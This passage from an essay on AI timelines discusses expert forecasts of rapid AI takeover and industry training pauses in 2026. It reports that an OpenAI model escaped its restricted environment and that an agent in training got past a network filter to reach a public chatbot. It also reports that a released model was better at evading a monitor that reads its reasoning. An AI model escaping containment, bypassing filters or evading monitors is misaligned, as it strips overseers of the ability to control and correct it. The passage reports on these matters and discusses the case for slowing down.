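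Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has become much more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. A takeover that soon would leave no time for a four-year doubling. Christiano is warning of a possibility rather than making a forecast, but he gives real weight to an outcome closer to his critics' view than to his own 2018 essay.

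Others have moved in the same direction. Kokotajlo said in November that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to come in 2027 after all. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are now treating a possibility as the baseline. Mother Jones notes that even most people who worry about extreme risks still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

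### Pauses and deliberate delay

All these forecasts could be wrong if people choose to slow down. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused part of its training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

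The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had stopped training its most capable models. It permanently abandoned the affected run and said it might pause again. It resumed training on 1 October.

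OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)), so customers waited less than seven weeks longer for a new model. Anthropic began its own partial pause, freezing some training environments, stopping non-essential training, and moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

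OpenAI's two pauses together lasted three to four weeks. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a delay that long leaves it about 15% shorter than it would have been. The delay to the whole field would be smaller because other companies kept training.

In September Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, called for a much longer delay. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. He hoped to gain an extra year or two. At the same doubling time, the horizon would grow tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, The Indian Express reports, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

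The benefit of an extra year depends on when it comes. Before par-human STEM AI exists, an extra year would lengthen the first interval and let weaker AI spread further through the economy, bringing the world closer to Christiano's picture. Afterward, it would give people another year to study systems as capable as a good scientist. In either case, if companies keep buying chips during a slowdown, they will have far more computing power when they start again and could make up part of the lost time.

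A few weeks were not enough to solve the problems that led to the pauses. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a "High" rating for its ability to improve AI. OpenAI also found that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.
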